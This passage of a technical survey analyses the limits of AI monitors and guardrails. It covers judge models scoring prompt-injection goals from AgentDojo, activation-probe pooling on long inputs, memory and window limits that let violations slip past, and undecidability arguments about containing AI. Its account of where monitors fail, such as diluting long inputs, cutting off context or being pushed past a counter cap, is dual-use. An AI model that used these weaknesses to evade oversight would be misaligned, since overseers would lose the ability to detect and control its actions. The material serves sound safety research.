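The approval and custody rules are clearly languages, because the trace alone is enough to tell whether it complies. This isn't true of Ray's rule about emailing personal data. The sentence "she is away on Tuesday for treatment" is personal data if the recipient can tell who "she" is, and that may not be clear from the text of the email.

A company could replace the rule with one that has a definition. It could forbid any text that contains a string shaped like a phone number or a card number, which is an easy finite-state rule. It could also let a panel vote on every text. The panel's verdicts would define a language in the mathematical sense, but nobody could say what class it belonged to, so nobody could prove that it was beyond what a network can recognize.

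The hierarchy only ranks rules by what a machine has to store to apply them, so a rule that is hard for people to state may still be low in it. Recognising personal data may require understanding ordinary language, but that doesn't show that any adequate definition must be high in the hierarchy. The task may well be too hard for a given network, but the containment of one class in another is not evidence of that.

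For such rules, the limit on a monitor is how well its evidence separates violations from compliant actions. Ray analyses a judge, usually a language model, that gives each proposed action a score. A gate that uses the score can make two kinds of error: it can allow a violation (a miss) or block a compliant action (a false block). For each miss rate $\beta$, there is a lowest false-block rate that any decision rule using the same information can achieve:

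$$\mathrm{roc}(\beta) = \min\; P(\text{block} \mid \text{compliant}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{allow} \mid \text{violation}) \le \beta.$$

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule blocks an action when its score is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a compliant action. Varying that threshold traces a curve that gives the lowest achievable rate of missed violations for each rate of wrongly blocked actions. Both error rates can be zero only if violations and compliant actions never get the same score. No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can do better than this curve. Extra information can improve the curve, although a particular judge may use it poorly.

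Ray tested 23 judges, including open and commercial language models and dedicated guard models. Each judge scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The 97 ordinary user tasks counted as compliant, and the 35 goals that an attacker might plant counted as violations. A common measure of such judges is AUC, the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random compliant item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better.

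Ray then used a sample of known violations to set each judge's blocking threshold so that the expected miss rate would stay below a target. With a target of 5%, all 23 judges blocked everything because the samples were too small. With $n$ sample violations, the method sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score among them, where $k$ is $0.05(n+1)$ rounded down. Each sample contained half of the 35 violations, which makes $k$ zero. When $k$ is zero, the method blocks everything however good the judge is, so it needs a sample of at least 19 violations.

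With a target miss rate of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items. With a target of 20%, it missed about 14%, but the margin of error was too wide to confirm that it met the target. Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model, outputs only yes or no. On 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, it missed 15% of violations and blocked 9% of compliant actions. On AgentDojo, it missed 46% and blocked 10%. A judge's error rates therefore depend heavily on the kind of violation. The AgentDojo items were bare instructions without the surrounding conversation, so the results may not carry over to a monitor that reads the whole session.

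Another of Ray's experiments shows how much this context can matter. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the user had requested one call, and untrusted text returned by a tool had requested the other. A judge that sees only the call has to give both the same score, so it can't do better than chance, whatever its architecture. Given the context, a judge with 3 billion parameters scored the unauthorised call higher in 56% of pairs (counting ties as half), and one with 7 billion did so in 97%.

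### The ceiling of the whole monitor

Where a rule does have a class, the relevant ceiling is that of the whole monitor, including the step that turns a network's output into a verdict. *Activation probes*, for example, are small classifiers that read the internal vectors of the model they monitor. The model computes these vectors anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Many probes score each position in the text and then pool the scores into one number, for instance by taking the average or the maximum.

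Suppose that each score depends only on the event at that position. If approvals score 1 and releases score −1, the average is negative exactly when releases outnumber approvals. No finite-state machine can detect this condition for traces of every length. Taking the maximum score can't detect it either, because repeating an event never changes the maximum. The traces *approve, release* and *approve, release, release* have the same maximum, but releases outnumber approvals only in the second.

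The maximum is better at detecting a single forbidden event. If that event scores 1 and all others score 0, the maximum is 1 at any length, but the average over $n$ events is $1/n$. An averaging probe with a threshold of 0.01 would miss the event in any trace of more than 100 events. In exact arithmetic, a threshold of zero would catch it, but real scores for harmless text are never exactly zero. So an average can check a property that is not finite-state but fail on one of the simplest finite-state properties, while a maximum does the reverse.

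Checking the approval rule takes both an average and a maximum. An average over the whole trace wrongly accepts *release, approve*, because the totals are equal by the end. But if attention inside the network computes a running average at every position, each position can be scored 1 if that average is negative and 0 otherwise. The maximum score then shows whether the rule was ever broken. Knowing the limits of the network alone, or of the probe alone, is therefore not enough to predict what the two can do together.

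A third method, attention pooling, takes an average in which softmax gives more weight to positions with higher relevance scores. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if these scores stay within fixed bounds, every position's weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the input length $n$ grows. The wider the bounds, the longer the input can be before this matters. If one token's score is 10 higher than all the others, it gets 96% of the weight among a thousand tokens but only 2% among a million. With a gap of 20, it still gets 99.8% among a million.

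*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods at Google DeepMind. The probes read the internal vectors of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test inputs consisted mostly of computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before, after or within the code. All the probes except the one in the last row of the table learned only from shorter inputs.

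| Pooling method | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over windows of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The average and attention probes missed most attacks in long inputs, as the $1/n$ calculation predicts. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-ten-million chance of a high score, independently of the others, about 10% of million-token inputs will contain at least one. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the fourth row for further work. It averages within short windows, which reduces the effect of a single stray token, and then takes the maximum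 over all windows. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

The two attention rows are evidence that the failures did not come from a limit on what the architecture can compute. Both probes have the same kind of architecture, but the one trained without long examples missed 88% of attacks in long inputs, while the one trained with them missed about 1%. Suitable weights for inputs of this length therefore exist, and training with long examples produced them at 22 times the cost. Kramár and colleagues also asked language models to classify the inputs directly. On long inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of attacks and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%.

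*LongGuard* (2026), which tests guard models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, restores detection without new training. One of its methods splits the input into chunks, so harmful text makes up a larger share of the chunk that contains it. Another sharpens the softmax in certain attention heads, which widens the gaps between relevance scores. Chunking works for a request that is harmful in itself, but it could fail for the revocation rule, because the revocation and the message may be in different chunks.

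The best pooling method also depends on the task. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detection of false statements in a model's answers. With one of the models tested, the maximum beat the average by 8.1 AUC points on answers of up to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points on answers of up to 1,024. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used texts of at most 512 tokens and got the best results without pooling, by reading only the last token's vector. This gave an AUC of 0.95, against 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the average. That vector can already contain information that the model's attention has gathered from earlier tokens.

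### Histories that collide

If a rule needs more memory than a monitor has, two histories that the rule treats differently must leave the monitor in the same state. Consider a deterministic monitor that reads the trace once and keeps $b$ bits of memory. Under the approval rule, the two histories can be runs of $i$ and $j$ approvals, with $i < j \le 2^b$. If the agent then proposes $i + 1$ releases, the last one is illegal after the first history but legal after the second. The monitor gives the same verdict on that release in both cases, so it errs on at least one of the two traces, neither of which has more than $2^{b+1}$ events.

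For the nesting rule with four kinds of task, there are $2^{2m}$ stacks of depth $m$, so two of them must collide once $2m$ exceeds $b$. Closing tasks from the top down exposes the difference between the two stacks within $m$ more events. If $b$ is even, the smallest depth that forces a collision is $b/2 + 1$, so each trace has at most $b + 2$ events.

| Memory | Approval rule: an error within | Nesting rule: an error within |
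|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2,048 events | 12 events |
| 32 bits | about 8.6 billion events | 34 events |
| 16,000 bits | a number of events with 4,817 digits | 16,002 events |

Real traces are too short for this to matter for the approval rule if the monitor uses even 32 bits well. They are also too short for the nesting rule at 16,000 bits, because the traces in the proof have about 8,000 tasks open at once. But the lengths at which an error is guaranteed assume a worst-case trace and a monitor that uses its memory perfectly, and a trained network may fail on much shorter traces.

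This argument doesn't apply to a transformer that can reread the entire trace, and the conditional result about the custody rule doesn't give a length at which such a transformer must fail. But if the monitor sees only the most recent $N$ events, collisions occur even for the easiest rules. Suppose the user revokes consent, $N$ other events follow, and the agent then tries to send a message. The monitor sees exactly what it would have seen without the revocation, so it either misses this violation or blocks the same message when consent is still in place.

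This happens in practice. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guardrail that compares a prompt's internal vectors with those of 100 stored examples. In one test, the guardrail had to detect answers that a given passage did not support. Each input contained the passage, followed by the question and answer. A 256-token limit cut off the question and answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens and in more than 60% of those between 257 and 1,000. The guardrail therefore could not distinguish between these truncated inputs when they differed only in the answer.

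Summaries can also cause collisions. *TRACE* (2026) tests monitors on records of agent activity that grow to more than 8,000 words. The safety score fell from about 78% to 55% for a monitor that kept a running text summary of fixed size, but only from about 79% to 76% for one that compressed the entire record before selecting the evidence. The first monitor had to select what to keep before it was clear which events would matter. Lack of space probably wasn't the problem, since a few words are enough to record that a user has revoked consent.

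The collision argument assumes a deterministic monitor. *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak, 2009) gives a randomized algorithm that checks strings with two kinds of bracket in one pass, using about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits of memory for $n$ symbols. For a million symbols that is about 20,000 bits, up to a constant factor, while an exact check needs about 500,000. The algorithm always accepts a correctly nested string and has only a very small probability of accepting an incorrect one. This holds for every string, even one chosen to cause an error, provided whoever chose it doesn't know the random numbers.

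The task can't be done with much less memory than that. *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (2010) proves that no randomised algorithm can do it with logarithmic memory in a few passes in the same direction. However, Magniez and colleagues give an algorithm that makes a second pass backwards and needs only about $(\log n)^2$ bits, or 400 for a million symbols before constant factors. An auditor could run this algorithm on a finished trace, but a gate couldn't, because it has to decide before the later events exist.

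### How often the error occurs

The collision argument proves that an error exists but doesn't show how many traces it affects. *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages* (Sin'ya, 2020) shows that this number can differ greatly even between two rules of the same class. The paper measures a language by the share of all strings that it contains, averaged over lengths, and examines how closely finite-state languages can approximate it from inside and outside. A monitor that approximates the legal traces from inside is sound, because it accepts only legal traces, while one that approximates them from outside is transparent, because it accepts every legal trace.

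A finite-state machine can approximate the language of strings with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s by counting the difference modulo 101 and accepting if the result is zero. It accepts every string in the language and wrongly accepts only about 1% of all strings, and a larger odd modulus reduces the error further. No similar approximation exists for the language of strings with more *a*s than *b*s. Any finite-state language contained in it includes a vanishing share of all strings, and any finite-state language that contains it includes nearly all strings. The equal-numbers language and the more-*a*s language are both context-free, and a single signed counter can recognise either.

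These percentages treat all strings as equally likely, which can be very misleading for monitors. If approvals and releases are equally likely at every step, only about 2.5% of sequences of 1,000 events comply with the approval rule. A monitor that checked only the first 1,000 events would therefore classify at least 97.5% of longer sequences correctly, because nearly all of them would already have broken the rule. Estimating how often a monitor disturbs legitimate work requires a model of legal traces.

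Take again the sound monitor that ignores any unused approvals beyond a cap $c$. Suppose that at each step the agent receives an approval with probability 0.4. Otherwise it uses up an approval by making a release, or does other work if no approval is left. Every trace is then legal. The probability of having at least $m$ unused approvals at any given moment is at most $(2/3)^m$, because releases tend to use up approvals faster than new ones arrive. Over $n$ events,

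$$P(\text{the count ever exceeds } c) \le n\,(2/3)^{c+1}.$$

For a million events, this is about one trace in a thousand with a cap of 50, and fewer than two in a trillion with a cap of 100. The monitor disturbs even fewer traces, because an uncounted approval does no harm until the agent tries to use it.

The estimate depends on how likely each trace is assumed to be. Suppose instead that all legal sequences of $n$ approvals and releases are equally likely, so nothing keeps the number of unused approvals down. That number then typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and in a million events it usually passes 1,000. For a cap $c$ well above $\sqrt{n}$, the share of traces that exceed the cap is about $2e^{-c^2/2n}$. With a million events, a cap of 5,000, which takes 13 bits, keeps this share below one in 100,000.

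These averages don't hold if somebody chooses the trace. Anyone who knows the cap can exceed it on purpose and make the monitor block a legal release every time, which is a nuisance but doesn't make the monitor unsound.

A different monitor with the same cap could be dangerous if it treats a full counter as "$c$ or more" and never subtracts again. It would never block a legal release, but once the counter is full it would allow any number of releases. Both monitors are finite-state and err only after the count has reached the cap, so they may look equally reliable on random traces. But only the first is still safe when an agent or user chooses the trace, and knowing that neither is exact does not show which one is safe.

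In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç (2021) develop a general theory of monitors like the capped counter. These monitors estimate quantities such as the longest time a server has taken to answer a request. A finite-state monitor can report this time correctly up to some limit, beyond which it underestimates. Each extra state can raise the limit. A monitor needs four counters to track the maximum times for two types of request exactly. With only three counters, it can track one type exactly while underestimating the other. Henzinger and Saraç argue that this trade-off between precision and resources should be central to the design of monitors.

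Nobody has a formula like the ones above for a learned monitor's error rate, so developers have to measure it. Results on short inputs can be a poor guide to performance on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted this. In another condition, where the transcript contained no information about the right answer, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of 50% at every length.

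Error rates can also change once a monitor starts blocking actions, because the agent then does something else. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks that contained planted instructions, with and without a gate. In 34 cases the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. In a set of 949 runs, the same gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

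In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to get formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, which filter harmful text. Since "harmful" has no definition in terms of strings, they defined it by example. They computed the vector each of 10,000 toxic texts produced just before a classifier's last step. They then drew boxes around these vectors and asked whether the classifier would flag every point inside.

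The last step computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function, so the lowest score in a box is at the corner where each $x_i$ takes its smallest allowed value if the weight $w_i$ is positive and its largest if $w_i$ is negative. Calculating the score at that corner is enough to answer the question for the whole box. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and all three failed the test with every arrangement of boxes.

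With a single box, this adds little to ordinary testing. Each classifier had already scored some of the 10,000 toxic texts far below its threshold, so a box that encloses those texts must fail. Kezins and colleagues could not turn the other failing points back into text, so it is unclear whether any real input would produce them. The test also leaves out the transformer that computes the vectors.

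Their second method estimates how much of the harmful region a classifier covers. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors and calculated the share above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These shares are not error rates on real text, since BERT caught 86 of 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but also raised false alarms on 100 harmless texts from 6 to 59.

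## Undecidable properties and claims that guardrails cannot work

Measured error rates apply only to particular monitors, but several papers claim that no guardrail of any design can be free of error, because even a Turing machine cannot solve some problems. Most of their proofs concern sets of programs, whereas the languages discussed so far are sets of traces.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

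Suppose an agent writes programs and submits them to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code alone whether each program will ever delete a file. A program is a string, so the programs that never delete a file form a language. This language is *undecidable*, which means no algorithm gives the right answer for every program in finite time.

The reason is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. If an algorithm $D$ could, we could write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program and uses $D$ to determine whether that program halts when given its own code. If $D$ outputs "halts", $G$ loops forever, and if $D$ outputs "runs forever", $G$ halts. $D$'s output is therefore wrong when $G$ is given its own code.

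A perfect gatekeeper would solve the halting problem. Given any program $P$, we can write a new program that first runs $P$ in a simulation, where $P$ can't touch real files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if $P$ halts.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof uses an idle program, which runs forever without doing anything, and a program $Q$, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. A program that simulates $P$ and then runs $Q$ will behave like $Q$ if $P$ halts, and like the idle program otherwise. Knowing whether this combined program has the property would therefore reveal whether $P$ halts.

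The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) lists some decidable properties, such as having fewer than a million states or stopping within 100 steps.

A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it deletes a file. The programs that delete a file therefore form a recursively enumerable language, at the top level of the Chomsky hierarchy. The programs that never delete a file form a language outside the hierarchy. If some machine could confirm every safe program, the gatekeeper could run both tests side by side and eventually get an answer for any program. One example, adapted from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes a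 file if it finds such a number. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

### Judging the program or judging the trace

The rule "never delete a file" is easy to enforce on traces, because a gate can block every *delete* event without any memory. The rule defines a finite-state language when the strings are traces, but a language that no Turing machine can recognize when the strings are programs. We therefore have to specify which strings the monitor reads before we can assign a rule to a class.

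Hamlen and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing a policy on an untrusted program.

| Method | What it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the program before it runs | Exactly the decidable policies | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Watch the run and intervene | Only policies whose violations a machine can confirm | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
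| Rewrite the program before it runs | Nearly all decidable policies and some that no monitor can enforce | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

Deciding in advance whether a program will ever write to the boot sector is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor avoids the question by stopping the program only when it is about to write there.

The secret-file policy concerns information flow, which a monitor can't check from a single run. A rewriter can change the program so that directory listings leave out the file, without first determining whether the program would react to it. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it.

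Monitors have trouble when they must act before a violation occurs. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. To know whether the announcement is true, a monitor would have to predict whether the first program will ever use the resource again, which is another instance of the halting problem. If the monitor waits until the first program does use it again, two programs may already be sharing the resource.

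A coding agent can cause a similar problem by asking to run a script. A gate that sees only this request has to evaluate the whole script before it runs, but a sandbox can check each file operation in the trace as it happens. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, recommend controlling actions at the system's boundary for this reason.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues from Rice's theorem that no runtime monitor can determine, for arbitrary programs, whether the next action will violate a policy. But a monitor that intercepts actions can wait for the program to attempt one and then check it against the trace so far, without having to predict it.

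### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that computability theory makes it impossible to contain an AI system far more capable than people. Their argument has three premises.

1. To contain the system, a control program must allow the system's program $R$ to run on an input $D$ exactly when the run will not harm humans, and must decide this before the run.
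2. $R$ can simulate every Turing machine, and $D$, which describes the state of the world, can include any input for one.
3. $R$'s programming language includes an operation that harms humans.

The proof is the same as for the file-deleting program. A program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then carries out the harmful operation does harm if and only if that machine halts. So no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether harm will result.

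It may still be possible to show that a particular system is safe, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Likewise, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes containment as unlikely to succeed, but also notes that the undecidability proof covers only arbitrary programs.

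The second premise is meant to close this gap by making the superintelligence as general as the set of all programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even if it does run them, being able to carry out any computation doesn't make it able to cause every effect. For example, an interpreter with no command for deleting files can simulate every Turing machine but will never delete a file.

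Alfonseca and colleagues consider such restrictions impractical. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take the state of the world as input. This is a serious practical concern, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem. Harm to people also differs from a *delete* event because it may come weeks after the action and depend on how others respond. A monitor would have to predict it, and the proof simply assumes a perfectly reliable definition of harm.

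They conclude that the best achievable error rate is small but positive. Under the theorem, all of those errors could be refusals of harmless programs.

### Incompleteness and adversarial prompts

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by one of its scientists that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof, which adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The set of prompts that a policy blocks is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block. A *checker* receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts if the proof is valid. The argument goes as follows.

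1. Choose a large number $n$. There are only finitely many programs of at most $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts $x$, it is therefore true that every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some blocked prompt. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first $x$ for which the checker accepts a proof.
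3. This search program has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and the rest of it has a fixed length. For large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs $x$, so the statement about $x$ is false. A checker that accepts only true statements can therefore never verify one of this kind.

Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't support that. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or will get past the guardrail. The policy also already blocks the prompts in these statements.

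A counterexample is a policy that blocks every prompt containing the string "bomb". A finite-state machine with five states enforces it without error. All three steps apply to this policy, because some of the blocked prompts need long programs and the checker can't prove that they do, yet no prompt evades the policy. People can still ask for a bomb in other words, but that is because the written policy fails to capture its purpose, not because of incompleteness.

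The search program goes through every member of the blocked set up to a given length. If that set is defined as all prompts that really are harmful, the program needs a procedure for telling which prompts are harmful, so the proof assumes that an exact guardrail exists.

Vassilev gives a second version for models with a limited context window. Only finitely many prompts fit in such a window, so a table could in principle hold the correct verdict for each. The proof also allows the statement about program length to be false for every blocked prompt, in which case the proof hasn't produced an unprovable truth.

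NIST's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update guardrails against them, and limit the damage when one succeeds. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is the record of successful attacks, including the near-perfect success rate against AI agents in a large public competition that Vassilev cites.

Vassilev also argues informally that a finite set of rules can't cover the unlimited ways of phrasing a harmful request. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly proves that a blacklist can't include every dangerous program if there are infinitely many. These limits apply to lists of individual programs or prompts, but a finite rule can cover infinitely many strings, as the five-state machine does.

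Amer and colleagues give a more precise result about guardrails on text. If a language model can produce every finite string, an exact guard for its outputs exists if and only if the policy is decidable. An exact guard would make the policy decidable because one could check any string by searching for a prompt and a random seed that make the model produce it, then running the guard. "Never output a false statement of arithmetic" is an undecidable policy, so every guard for it misclassifies infinitely many outputs. Amer and colleagues note that this sets no minimum for the average error, since those outputs may be very rare in practice.

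### Refusing, bounding and restricting

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs it must admit from those it must refuse, and lets it admit or refuse the rest. The gatekeeper then needs only a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, it could admit programs written in a small language with no command for deleting files, and refuse everything else.

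A gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of checkable rules that never admits an unsafe program leaves out a safe program of about the same length as the rules. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some adversarial ones, however, the difficulty came from the adversarial programs and was not typical. It is usually acceptable for a gatekeeper to reject a program that was deliberately made hard to check.

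Undecidability also disappears when memory or time is limited. A deterministic program with $b$ bits of memory and no new input has at most $2^b$ states. If it hasn't stopped or deleted a file after $2^b$ steps, it has repeated a state and will stay in the same loop forever. But for one kilobyte of memory, $2^b$ has 2,467 digits. Pérez-Acle shows that, with a time limit, a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs, so it may do no better than running them in a sandbox.

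It can still be possible to determine whether every program halts if the programs are limited in size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that experts believed about 40 five-state Turing machines would never halt, though nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none of them do. No single method can determine which machines halt for every size.

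*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that finite hardware doesn't make alignment verifiable, citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem. By that theorem, no algorithm can tell for every sentence of first-order logic whether some finite structure satisfies it. But the theorem covers finite structures of every size, while a given computer has one known size, so the theorem doesn't make that computer's behaviour undecidable.

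*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from proven parts that are certain to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, and a judge can then inspect the output and replace it with an approved default if necessary. If the network runs in a loop as an agent, it is no longer guaranteed to finish unless something limits the number of steps.

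A program's behaviour across all inputs can be undecidable even if the program always halts. For example, a program could read a number $n$, simulate another program $P$ for $n$ steps, and delete a file if $P$ has halted by then. It halts on every input, but whether it ever deletes a file depends on whether $P$ halts. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by also fixing the input size at $L$ bits, which leaves $2^L$ inputs to check. Filtering each output as it appears takes much less computation, provided that a correct judge exists.

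Separate results based on cryptographic assumptions show that a filter with much less computing power than the model it monitors may have to fail even when an exact filter exists.

### Policies that never block anything

Undecidability can also affect the policy itself. Someone who writes a policy for an agent may want to know whether it can ever block anything, since a policy that never does probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can determine this for every policy written with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero.

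The proof uses Marvin Minsky's result that two such counters can simulate a Turing machine. One counter holds the contents of the tape as a single number, and the other provides working space. To double the number, for example, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 2 to the second. A policy can advance this simulation by one step at each event and forbid sending messages once the simulated machine halts, so it can block a message if and only if that machine halts. A gate can still enforce the policy without error, because it only has to update the counters after each event.

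The question is decidable for simple caps. In Ray's decidable class, counters only go up, and a policy may compare each counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. Under a cap of 1,000 dollars, all totals above 1,000 are equivalent, so the analysis needs only 1,002 values per counter. It needs to follow only one recipient, since exceeding the cap for any recipient violates the policy. The analysis uses memory at most polynomial in the length of the policy. The class includes the payment cap and the revocation rule.

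If a policy could compare rising counters with each other, the difference between two of them could go up and down, and the problem would return. The approval rule compares approvals with releases, so it falls outside Ray's class. It is still decidable because a pushdown machine can check it, and an algorithm can determine whether any given pushdown machine ever reaches a particular state. No algorithm can do this for every linear-bounded machine, the next level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

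## Adding reasoning steps or an external memory

No redesign lets a monitor decide an undecidable question, but the limits of fixed depth and bounded memory come from how the network runs, which a developer can change. The monitor can write intermediate text before it gives a verdict, or use a separate memory. The developer can also leave the record-keeping to an ordinary program and use the network only to recognise events.

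### Writing before answering

Let $f$ be the function by which a transformer maps a string to its next token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe repeated use of $f$ by

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x)),$$

where the dot joins two strings. The token written at the last step is the verdict, and the tokens before it are the *chain of thought*. Every new token passes through all the layers and can draw on everything written so far. A 40-layer transformer that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform about 40,000 successive rounds of computation instead of 40.

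The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length $n$. All rows of the table assume log precision.

| Steps | Languages the transformer can recognise | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC0 | Softmax |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only languages in TC0 | Softmax |
| Proportional to $n$ | All finite-state languages, and at most context-sensitive ones | Average hard |
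| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly those that a Turing machine decides in polynomial time | Average hard |
| Unlimited | All recursively enumerable languages | Softmax |

Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result that a transformer with logarithmically many reasoning steps stays within TC0. With $c\log_2 n$ steps and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 V}$ possible chains, which is polynomial in $n$. A circuit can check every token of every chain in parallel, testing whether it is the one the transformer would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its last token. The circuit's depth is still constant, so the transformer still cannot check the custody rule if TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem for which logarithmically many steps would help.

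If the monitor writes one reasoning step per event, a few layers are enough to check the custody rule at any trace length, because no step has to combine a long series of swaps. On the trace *swap 1–3, swap 3–5, 3 signs*, the monitor writes the holder after each swap, first "3" and then "5". It then compares the signature with the last holder it wrote and answers "violation". Each step needs only the previous holder, which is the last token written, and the next event, which the monitor can find by its position, as it does for the plan rule. For each swap, a table of five holders and ten swaps gives the new holder.

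The same method works for any finite-state machine. Merrill and Sabharwal extend it to Turing machines by having the transformer write one token per step of the machine. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position. It then looks for the most recent step at which the head was in that position and reads the symbol written at that step.

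The lookup is difficult because attention computes averages, not sums. At step $i$, the transformer has the position $x$ only as the fraction $x/i$, so equal positions at different steps look different. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. They form the vector $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$ and scale it to length 1, which removes $i$. If two steps have positions $q$ and $k$, the product of their vectors is

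$$\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 only if $q = k$. For positions 100 and 101, however, it falls short of 1 by only about five billionths. Softmax would hardly distinguish them, so the proof assumes average hard attention.

A Turing machine with several tapes can check each of the seven example rules in time proportional to $n$. For the plan rule, it copies the plan onto a second tape and compares the actions with it as they arrive. Under these assumptions, linearly many written tokens are therefore enough for all seven rules, but not for every language. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Turing machine can reproduce $t$ steps of the transformer in about $t^2 + n^2$ steps, or with memory proportional to $t + \log n$. With linearly many steps, the transformer can therefore recognise only context-sensitive languages. It also can't recognise every context-free language unless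 they can all be recognised in roughly quadratic time, which no known algorithm achieves.

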